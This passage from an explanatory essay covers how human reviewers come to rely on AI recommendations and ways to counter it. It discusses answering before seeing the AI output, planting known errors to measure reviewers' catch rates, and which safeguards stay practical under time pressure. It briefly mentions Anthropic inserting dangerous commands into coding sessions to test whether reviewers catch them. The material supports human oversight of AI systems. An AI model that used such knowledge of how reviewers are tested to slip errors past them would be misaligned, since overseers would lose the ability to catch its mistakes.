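In Fogliato and colleagues' study, radiologists who answered before seeing the AI system's output were more accurate when the system was wrong (66 percent against 62) and less accurate when it was right (94 percent against 96). These figures cover only the findings on which experts disagree least, and the differences could be due to chance. If the differences are real, answering first improves accuracy only when the system is wrong more than a third of the time. This system was right 94 percent of the time across all findings, and at that rate answering first would lower accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points.

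The formula counts every mistake equally, which is often unreasonable. With the same figures, answering first would still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong recommendation were more than about eight times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That is plausible for a command that could delete a customer's database, but much less plausible for a helpfulness score.

Prompting people to think doesn't always reduce their reliance on wrong advice. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, in which three such methods failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. They were especially ineffective among people who don't enjoy demanding mental work. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who enjoy such work also gained the most.

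### Planting known errors

An organisation can check whether any of these safeguards works by planting errors in ordinary work and counting how many the reviewers catch. Anthropic did this when it inserted dangerous commands into coding sessions. Planted errors mainly measure the problem, though reviewers who know about them may also read more carefully.

Estimating a reviewer's catch rate usefully takes a fair number of planted errors. If an insurance reviewer catches 15 of 25, her catch rate is 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 40 to 80 percent. With 100 planted errors and the same catch rate, the interval would be about 50 to 70 percent. A reviewer who scores 200 answers a day, four of them planted, would reach 25 errors in just over six days and spend about 2 percent of her time on them. A company with ten such reviewers could reach 100 errors in three days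 by pooling their results.

The company should also measure how many correct recommendations its reviewers reject. A reviewer who learns that some scores are deliberately wrong could catch every planted error by distrusting every score. To detect this, the company could have a second person carefully re-examine a random sample of ordinary cases without seeing the AI score. It also has to remove the planted errors before they reach a customer or the next model's training data.

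### What is practical when time is short

Written reasons are the hardest safeguard to keep up under pressure. A seven-minute task was too much for many British probation staff. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) reports similar objections from six eye specialists at a Danish hospital, who were asked about three ways to reduce anchoring on an AI system they already used. They worried that the added steps would cancel out the time the system saved, and that writing down their reasons would duplicate the patient's record.

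Recording a first number takes a few seconds if the reviewer was going to read the work anyway. It can also help under a time limit, as it did in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment. A reviewer who has been approving outputs without reading them will also need time to read them. If she doesn't have enough, she will probably type a careless first number, and the safeguard won't work.

Hiding the verdict also needs no extra form, but reviewers then lose the time and accuracy that good advice would have given them. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective prompts only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. A company could hide the AI grader's score where the grader is often wrong or a mistake would be serious, and show it everywhere else. A judge with 30 cases to prepare could pick out those where a long prison term is possible and, only in those,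 write down a tentative sentence before reading the recommendation.
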